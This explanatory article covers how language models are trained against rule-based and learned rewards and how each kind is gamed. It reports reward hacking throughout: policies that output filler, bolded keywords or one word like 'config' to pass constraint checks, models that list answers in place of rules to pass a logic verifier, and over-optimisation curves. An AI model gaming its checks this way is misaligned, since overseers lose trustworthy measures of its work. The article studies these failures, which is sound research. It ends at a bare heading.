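# Rule-based and learned rewards in training language models: how each is gamed and what happens when they are mixed

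## How a language model is trained against a score

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first fit the network to an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes an example. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

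Post-training usually begins with imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce sample answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, some procedure gives each one a number, and an algorithm changes the network to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the number a reward and the model being trained the policy. The policy learns only through the reward at this stage, so the source of the reward matters a great deal. That source may be a few lines of hand-written code or a second neural network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The two fail in different ways, and developers often use both on the same model.

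### One training step

Suppose a user asks a model to "explain photosynthesis in exactly 50 words". *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) splits prompts like this into a request (explain photosynthesis) and a constraint (exactly 50 words). A good answer has to meet both.

In a training step on this prompt, the policy first generates several answers, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm compares the rewards and adjusts the network's weights slightly. The next step uses new prompts and the updated policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a version called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At each step, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32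 questions, which comes to more than five million scored answers over the whole run.

DeepSeek used an algorithm of its own, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is now common. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better an answer did than the others written for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of all the answers in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from that mean. Take four answers to the photosynthesis prompt and a piece of code that gives 1 to any answer of exactly 50 words and 0 to the rest:

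- Answer A is a clear and correct explanation in 50 words.
- Answer B is the word "green" fifty times.
- Answer C is a clear and correct explanation in 52 words.
- Answer D is a muddle of 40 words.

The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Answers A and B therefore get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and answers C and D get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. (Some software computes the standard deviation with a slightly different divisor, which gives ±0.87 and changes nothing else.) A positive advantage makes an answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, while a cap on each update keeps any single change small. The update therefore promotes fifty repetitions of "green" as strongly as a good explanation, and it makes a good explanation that is two words too long less probable.

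Under this formula, the absolute size of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages, so scores of 10, 10, 6, 6 produce the same advantages as 1, 1, 0, 0. A rare success counts for more than a common one. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the successful answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. When all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. Some researchers object to dividing by the standard deviation. As Lambert explains, the division inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits it, but the policy then learns less from hard prompts that it only occasionally gets right.

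The reward applies to the whole answer, and GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. If a 50-word explanation with one false sentence gets a positive advantage, training makes that sentence more probable along with the rest.

### The KL penalty

Nothing so far stops the policy from drifting into very strange text, provided the text scores well. The usual restraint is a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, together with a charge for moving away from it. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which is zero when the two are identical. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to language models, subtracted it from the reward:

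$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the raw reward, $\pi$ the probability that the policy gives the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability that the reference model gives it. The logarithm is zero for an answer that is equally probable under both models, and about 6.9 for one that is a thousand times more probable under the policy than under the reference model. The developer chooses $\beta$, which can make the penalty large or negligible. DeepSeek set it to 0.001 for R1-Zero. With that value, the formula would subtract about 0.007 points for the answer that had become a thousand times more probable, compared with a reward of 1 for being right. (GRPO puts the penalty into the training objective instead of the reward, but for the same purpose.) DeepSeek also replaced the reference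 model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so drift was then measured from that newer model.

According to *Learning to summarize*, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to the text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports from earlier experiments that language models trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty often end up writing nonsense.

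The penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that it slows training and may not improve the final result, and that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. There is some reason to drop it there, because a word counter works equally well on ordinary and bizarre text, whereas a network that learned from ordinary answers may give a bizarre one almost any score. But dropping the penalty also removes a pull towards ordinary answers, which is useful for the photosynthesis prompt because a model rarely writes "green" fifty times unless it is rewarded for doing so.

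### Three sources of a score

Code is the simplest source of a score. For the photosynthesis prompt, it splits the answer at the spaces, counts the pieces and returns 1 if there are 50. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with a known solution, and for a programming task, it runs the submitted program against tests. Researchers call this kind of check a verifier, and they call training against it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier takes very little compute to run and gives the same answer the same score every time. But it can only score what someone knows how to check with code, and nobody knows how to write a check for "explains photosynthesis well".

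A language model can judge qualities that code cannot if it is given a rubric, which is a list of criteria in plain language. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt that asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts. Its ten items range from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to a requirement for language that stimulates curiosity. A rubric for photosynthesis might give 5 points for naming light, water and carbon dioxide as inputs, 3 points for naming sugar and oxygen as outputs, and −2 for any factual error. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calculates the reward by adding the points for those criteria and dividing by the total of the positive points. An answer that names everything gets 8/8, or 1, if it has no errors, and 6/8, or 0.75, if it contains an error.

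The remaining source of scores uses no written criteria. People compare two answers, such as two explanations of photosynthesis, and pick the better one. A neural network trained on many thousands of these choices learns to predict them. This learned reward model can then give a single number to an answer that no person has seen. A language model can also make the choices. For the reward model used in R1's helpfulness training, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs and used its own model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge them.

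These sources would score the four answers differently. Code gives the repetitions of "green" the same score as the good 50-word explanation. The rubric above would give the repetitions no points, but it would score the 50-word and 52-word explanations the same because none of its criteria mentions length. A learned reward model would very likely score both good explanations far above the other two answers, but its scores probably wouldn't reflect the two extra words. Few people count words when they choose between explanations, so the training data would contain little information about small differences in length.

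### A score stands in for what people want

Ackermann and colleagues describe all three sources as proxies. The true reward would rank answers as the developers want them ranked, but nobody can compute it, so training uses something that resembles it. The resemblance can be poor, as in one example from Yoon and colleagues. DeepSeek V4 Pro received a request with the constraint that the answer include exactly five numbers, and it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passes the check. Language-model judges rated that answer 2.00 on a scale from 1 to 10, and they rated the model's answer to the same request without the constraint 9.33.

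Reward hacking means scoring higher on the reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. It requires no cunning from the policy. If the policy happens to write "green" fifty times and the code returns 1, the update makes that answer more probable, so the policy writes it more often and training reinforces it further. The policy must first produce the behaviour, however, and Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable only when the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Some authors reserve "reward hacking" for cases where the true result gets worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats a rising average reward alongside falling performance on the intended task as its signature. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the reward still climbs while true quality declines.

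The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This is known as Goodhart's law, and its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) illustrates it with exams. Exam results normally track what students know, but students under enough pressure to score well may cheat, and their results then rise without any gain in knowledge.

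Karwowski and colleagues built small simulated worlds (grids, trees, random networks of states) in which they knew both the true reward and the proxy, and optimised the proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. In their geometric explanation, the available policies form a many-sided solid, each reward is a direction, and training climbs in that direction until it reaches a corner. If the proxy points only slightly away from the true reward, training on either one ends at the same corner, so using the proxy does no harm. Beyond a critical angle, the two end at different corners. The 19.3% depends on the mix of simulated worlds, so it can't be used to predict how often this happens in language models, but the experiments show that an imperfect proxy can be harmless.

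### Two ways for a score to be wrong

The word counter correctly counts 50 words in the "green" answer, but its score is wrong because it has no term for the explanation. This kind of omission is misspecification. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as a failure to preserve order, in which the true objective ranks one answer above another but the proxy does not.

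A score can also misjudge what it is supposed to measure, which is called estimation error. Code that splits text at spaces treats "light-dependent" as one word, so an answer may pass or fail because of a hyphenated word that its reader would have counted differently. Terms vary between authors. Gupta and Joshi distinguish misspecified criteria from wrong verdicts, while *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) distinguishes misspecification from the statistical error that arises when the training data cover only some of the possible answers.

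Both code and learned models suffer from omissions and misjudgement. Even mathematics checkers, which seem exact, can reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

Learned reward models misjudge even the preferences they were trained on. In *Learning to summarize*, people improved summaries with small edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%, so the model was more biased towards length than people were. Even a model that predicted human choices perfectly would reward what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits them, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from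 Human Feedback* points out. It would also reduce to one number the views of evaluators whose measured agreement ranges from 63% to 77% in the studies that the paper cites.

A hand-written check usually measures something narrow fairly well, so most of the risk lies in what it leaves out. A learned reward model is meant to measure overall quality, which leaves out less but is much harder to measure accurately, especially in answers unlike the model's training data. A judge model with a rubric can fail in both ways, because the rubric may be incomplete and the judge's verdicts may be wrong.

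Some estimation errors do much more harm than others. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, entirely at random. Good answers then score 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.1, so good answers still score higher, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. This mostly just slows training. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards, though Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. An error that the policy can cause at will is far worse. In another experiment, on arithmetic, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

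Misspecification is much more like the "python" case than the random one, because the reward omits the same thing on every answer. The word counter always gives full marks to fifty repetitions of "green". More data can improve a learned reward model, and a better parser can fix how hyphenated words are counted. But even a perfect word counter does not measure the explanation, so the reward needs another term to score it.

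## Rewards written as rules: what they check and what they miss

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built entirely from instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas". It leaves out instructions like "write with a funny tone", because people can disagree about whether an answer followed them. IFEval has 25 types of instruction, including limits on words or paragraphs, required and forbidden keywords, a closing postscript and text all in capitals. Each of its 541 prompts combines a request with one or more of these constraints. IFEval was designed to test finished models, but developers later used its checks as rewards.

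### From a constraint to a check

Each type of constraint becomes a short Python function with blanks for the details. Simplified versions of three such functions look like this:

```python
def exact_words(answer, n):
    return len(answer.split()) == n

def no_commas(answer):
    return "," not in answer

def keyword(answer, word, n):
    return answer.lower().count(word) >= n
```

Suppose the photosynthesis prompt now asks for exactly 50 words, no commas and at least two mentions of chlorophyll. A program sets the parameters (50, "chlorophyll", 2) and runs all three functions on the answer. None of the functions takes the request to explain photosynthesis as an input.

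The same is true of real benchmark items. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, shows a sample item that asks for the keyword "kaleidoscope" once, "nebula" twice and so on up to "paradox" seven times. The item contains the prompt, the name of the check and its settings, but its target answer field is empty.

Even simple checks can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting symbols break an exact text match and a correct answer fails. They therefore added a loose score, which passes an answer if the original or any of seven altered copies passes the check. The copies leave out the formatting symbols, the first line, the last line or some combination of these. The loose score accepts the bold postscript, but it can also accept an answer that exceeds its word limit, because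 deleting a line shortens it. GPT-4, which predates the benchmark, met every constraint on 76.89% of prompts under the strict score and 79.30% under the loose one, so errors of this type had little effect on its result.

Models soon did well on the 25 types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, note that models with as few as two billion parameters were scoring above 80%. They suspected that models had overfitted to these constraints, so they wrote 58 new ones and attached them to requests from real users. Some of the new constraints are odd, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet or including two statements for every question. On the resulting benchmark, IFBench, leading models of the time such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

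### Adding up the checks

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 constraints for training and used the checks as a reward. They call the method IF-RLVR, meaning RLVR applied to instruction following. The reward for an answer to a prompt with $n$ constraints is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the result of check $i$ (1 for a pass in the simplest case), and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer chooses. Yoon and colleagues use the plain average of the checks, so an answer that passes two out of three gets 0.67. Partial credit is useful in training because the policy can learn from an answer that meets only some of the constraints.

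A good 50-word explanation of photosynthesis passes only one of the three checks, and scores 0.33, if it contains two commas and mentions chlorophyll once. An answer made of "green" 48 times and "chlorophyll" twice passes all three and scores 1. If the other three answers in its GRPO group each score 0.33, the update favours the filler over them. Each added constraint is another way for a real explanation to fail, but most constraints are easy to meet with filler.

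Adding constraints to training prompts helps the policy learn to follow them. Pyatkin and colleagues attached up to six constraints to each request from an existing training set, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. Training with five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Training on a wider range of values than the test's, such as more varied sentence limits, worked about as well as training on the test's own range, and often better.

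### Training on the rules alone

Pyatkin and colleagues applied this recipe to Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model had already been trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers and no separate reward model. In the new training, the reward came only from the checks. The table gives scores before and after this training.

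| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | constraints of types used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | new types of constraint | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, word-level part | rules about individual words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | open-ended answers, rated by a language model | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 68.7 | 66.4 |

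The policy had not trained on the IFBench constraints, so its gain there shows that it had learned something more general than the 54 templates. The loss on AlpacaEval 2 is also large. Before DPO the model scored 12.4, so training on the rules undid more than half of what preference training had added. Adding a learned reward model to the checks avoided most of this loss but gave smaller gains on the constraints. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge changed much less, which suggests that the model kept most of its abilities but wrote worse open-ended answers.

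In one extreme case, the prompt describes a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and would sell 25 more for every yuan it took off the price. The task is to find the price cut that gives the highest profit, in a response of at least 972 words that uses "interview" at least five times, includes the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlights at least six passages. The trained model wrote those five words in bold, over and over, and never mentioned flowers. The reward did not check the answer, although a program could easily have verified that the best cut is 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan.

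The reward in a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had the same kind of gap. It checked only whether the model put its final answer to a school mathematics problem inside the requested tags. Over 100 training steps, the share of answers in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while the share with the right number fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of that fall came in the first 20 steps, when accuracy dropped to 0.060. A second run gave 70% of the weight to the correct number and 30% to the format. Accuracy then rose from 0.258 to 0.325, and format from 0.390 to 0.838. These are single runs on a very small model (half a billion parameters), so the exact figures mean little, but adding a rule that checked the number clearly repaired the omission.

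### How much of the loss comes from the constraints

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Even an excellent writer would produce a worse recipe under that rule, so a lower rating would not be evidence of reward hacking. A fair test has to separate the quality lost to the constraint from the quality lost to training.

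Yoon and colleagues used IF-RLVR to train models in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a thinking mode in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and Tülu 3 8B. They then measured constraint satisfaction and response quality on IFBench. Constraint satisfaction is the percentage of outputs that pass the checks. Response quality is a judge model's rating, from 1 to 10, of how well the output answers the request, made without seeing the constraint. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Response quality fell in all five settings, and its average dropped from 4.51 to 2.96.

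The difficulty of meeting constraints can explain only part of the quality loss in these averages. Quality dropped by 2.05 points on prompts that went from failing to passing, where a policy that starts following a difficult constraint will probably write a worse answer. But it also dropped by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed the check before training, and there the old policy had already written a better answer that met the same constraint.

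In one case, a user asked what a piece of Python code did and required that no word appear more than five times in the answer. Before training, the model gave a short, accurate explanation that passed the check and received a quality rating of 7. After training, it answered only "config", which also passed because it repeated no words, but received a rating of 1.

Quality fell most on constraints about individual words, which the models had failed most often before training. Constraint satisfaction also rose most on these, and answers became much shorter. Qwen3-1.7B's average answer over the whole benchmark shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Short answers leave fewer chances to break a rule about words. Hard constraints also give training more room to raise the reward, since the policy fails most of them at first.

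The judge is instructed to consider depth and creativity, so some of the lower ratings may reflect a preference for longer answers. But results were similar on three other benchmarks, which use written criteria, with IF-RLVR improving on the original models in only 14 of 45 comparisons. On ComplexBench, one of the three, scores for format and length rose in four of the five settings, while scores for usefulness and factual accuracy fell in all five. Tülu 3 8B, for example, gained about 4 points on format and lost about 9 on usefulness.

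### The missing term

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule, a basic identity about conditional probabilities. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer. A model that followed instructions well would choose answers that are probable given both the request and the constraints:

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \frac{p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it does not affect which answer is best. The first factor in the numerator, $p(c \mid x, y)$, concerns whether the answer satisfies the constraints, which a verifier measures. The second, $p(y \mid x)$, is the probability of the answer as a reply to the request alone, and the IF-RLVR reward has no term for it.

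For the original photosynthesis prompt with its 50-word limit, fifty repetitions of "green" get a first factor of 1 and a second factor close to zero. A good 52-word explanation gets a first factor of 0. A good 50-word explanation scores high on both factors, so it has the highest product.

The second factor can be estimated from the probability that the original model assigns to each token of an answer, given only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 for answers written before training to −5.91 for those written after it. This means the probability of a typical token fell from about 22% to about 0.3%. The trained model was writing answers that the original would almost never have given to the same request.

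The KL penalty should discourage this, but Yoon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, the same weak setting that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. They also tried larger values on Qwen3-1.7B. At 0.05, response quality stayed at its original 3.98, but mainly because the policy learned little. Constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, compared with 41.44 at 0.001.

Probability is only a rough guide to quality, since dull or repetitive text can also be highly probable. When Yoon and colleagues simply added a bonus for high probability, Qwen3-1.7B wrote long, repetitive answers with an average quality of 1.91. Their eventual remedy, CALIF, therefore rewards probability only within limits.

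### Evidence from released models

The same pattern appears in released models. OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes three pairs of checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In all three pairs, Yoon and colleagues found that the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse responses. The training also covered other tasks, so the comparison can't show that the constraint checks alone caused the decline in quality, but the controlled experiments make them a likely cause.

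Yoon and colleagues also tested leading models, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, and found that models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. They compared some models' responses with and without constraints. All of these models answered the plain requests well, but quality dropped most after adding a constraint in the models with the highest constraint satisfaction. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply of "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is one example. This evidence is weaker than the training experiments because the models differ in many ways and some of the drop is a reasonable consequence of obeying the constraint. But it does undermine using these scores as a general measure of instruction following. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses only IFBench's constraint scores for that purpose.

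### When the check is exact and the specification is not

A common argument for rule rewards is that they are hard to manipulate. This is true of a word counter. A confident tone or a flattering opening doesn't change the count, though either might raise the score from a learned reward model. The flower-shop output does contain "interview" more than five times, and "config" does avoid repetition, so the policy passed both checks without fooling them. The problem was that the developers had specified only part of what they wanted.

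Some rule rewards also contain programming errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives examples from coding tasks, such as a verifier that runs only the visible tests or accepts a program's printed output as proof that it works. The paper recommends fuzzing the verifier before training, or feeding it many strange inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. Fuzzing could catch an error such as a miscounted hyphen, but a tester who looks only for such errors would miss anything the reward was never written to check.

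*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a gap in the verifier for a logic task. A model receives descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and must find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the model's rule to those same trains and checks the directions. Some models listed the answers instead, as in "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east". The list passed because every direction was correct, but it did not explain the difference and would be useless for a new train.

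To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5 Nano passed the original check but failed the renamed one on 368 of 1,000 tasks, while the larger GPT-5 did so on only 4. GPT-5 Mini did so more often at higher reasoning effort, with no cases at low effort, 32 at medium and over 80 at high.

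Helff and colleagues link the behaviour to training with verifiable rewards, because they found no cases in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or other models that they believe had no such training. This comparison is suggestive at best, because they had to infer how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo 3 models that had this training also produced no lists. However, OLMo 3.1 32B, which had the same training as one of those two but for longer, produced 13 lists.

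The training experiment is much stronger evidence. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, trained in the same way except that one copy's verifier used the original names and the other's used the changed names. With the original names, the rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated, reaching a gap of about 3.5 points by step 500 on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the changed names, the gap stayed near zero. The first verifier had applied its test correctly throughout, and a more complete test removed the incentive to list names. However, a long list that described each train by its colours and lengths would still pass the more complete test, because it would survive the renaming.

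Developers can keep adding rules like this. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes a version of IFEval that gives zero to any answer that is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, however many constraints it meets. Used as a reward, this version would penalise the flower-shop output but would be less effective against "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which is short and in no particular language. Someone also still has to define "incoherent" in code or let a model decide, and letting a model decide brings back the errors of judgement that rules were meant to avoid.

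### Which gaps training makes worse

Training does not always make a model exploit a gap in its verifier more often. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak and strengthened sets of programming tests, and its results suggest that the trained model's wrong programs were ones the original model already produced. In other experiments, including the one by Helff and colleagues, exploitation increased during training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that the result depends partly on the number of prompts for which the verifier accepts the same wrong answer.

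One experiment used a tiny network that multiplies single digits, with 64 multiplication prompts and a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each as well as the right one. In one version every prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, and in another all 64 shared the same one, so the verifier made equally many errors in both. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. Afterwards, the share was 2.5% when each prompt had its own wrong answer and 16% when all the prompts shared one, though individual runs in the shared version ranged from 2% to 56%. With GRPO, the shared error grew far more, by 66 percentage points on average.

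The explanation is that the same network weights produce the answers to all the problems. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 97 for one multiplication problem and rejects it for the other 63. Training on the first problem makes 97 more probable, but training on the others makes it less probable, even for the first problem. If the verifier accepts 97 for every problem, no training makes it less probable. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

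Constraint checks seem close to the bad case. A word counter accepts filler whatever the request, so training rarely penalises the model for ignoring the request. This is an extrapolation from Li and colleagues, who studied identical two-digit answers in a network of about 100,000 parameters and planted the errors themselves. In some settings, the direction of the effect also changed with the size of the training steps. They present their explanation of the conflicting results in language models as a hypothesis.

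Their last experiment compared two repairs to a verifier that removed the same number of errors. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted for every prompt, and the other removed wrong answers specific to single prompts. Removing the shared error led to higher true accuracy, by 8 points with small training steps and 38 points with larger ones. The verifier's reward stayed at 0.973 or above in every case, so a developer watching the training curve would have seen no sign of trouble. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves more generally that even the complete record of a training run can be insufficient to determine how many of the rewarded answers were correct. Its proposed correction therefore uses a separate check, in which a sample of the answers is labeled right or wrong.

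## Rewards learned from preferences: how they are trained and over-optimised

Unlike a word counter, a learned reward model scores the answer as a whole. Developers usually build one by adding an output for the score to an existing language model.

### From choices to scores

The training data contain choices between two answers, while the reward has to be a number. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects them. It assumes that every answer has a score $r$ and that the probability of answer $a$ beating answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

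$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

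$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, w_i) - r(x_i, l_i)\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the winning answer in pair $i$ and $l_i$ the losing one. Suppose the network scores a clear explanation of photosynthesis one point above a muddled one. The pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the labeller chose the clear explanation and 1.31 if the labeller chose the muddled one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the labeller's choice almost three times as hard.

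The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 points to every answer to a prompt changes neither the loss nor GRPO's advantages. The size of the differences can still matter. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every reward under a KL penalty has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore produce different policies, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards as GRPO does.

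A more serious gap is that a label records which answer won but not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out. If the winning answers are usually both more accurate and longer, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding accuracy, length or both.

### Accurate near the training data

Developers minimise the reward model's loss on pairs of answers that an early version of the policy wrote. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, and the loss on its new answers may be much higher. Ackermann and colleagues write the loss as an average over a particular policy's answers, which makes explicit that a fixed reward model's accuracy changes when the policy does.

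*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the consequences. A policy can give a good answer, a fair one or a bad one, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. If only the bad answer has that feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the bad answer scores highest. But the policy rarely gives the bad answer, so about 96% of pairs drawn from it would not contain one, and the reward would always rank the good answer above the fair one.

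Under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The table shows what happens as the penalty weakens.

| Policy | Good | Fair | Bad | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
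| $\beta = 0.02$ | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward rises throughout. Quality rises at first, while the policy is mostly replacing fair answers with good ones, then falls as the bad answer replaces the others.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in real language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

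They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers, keeps the one with the highest proxy score and leaves the policy's weights alone. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

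The fitted numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. It reaches zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the gold score peaks at

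$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and returns to its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always about 2.7 times as far. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak comes near $d = 4.5$ with a gain of 1.8, and the whole gain has gone by about $d = 12.2$. Small changes in $\beta$ matter a lot. At $\beta = 0.3$, the peak moves out to about 10.3 and the gain there rises to 3.1. In the experiments, a single $\alpha$ served for reward models of every size, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew, so larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the decline.

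Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it also accurately predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at the origin, so it can't describe the very start of training.

More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The size of the policy made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not seem to find the reward model's errors sooner. That comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. Their set-up treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it leaves out any gap between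 what labellers choose and what people want.

### Why noise alone cannot explain the decline

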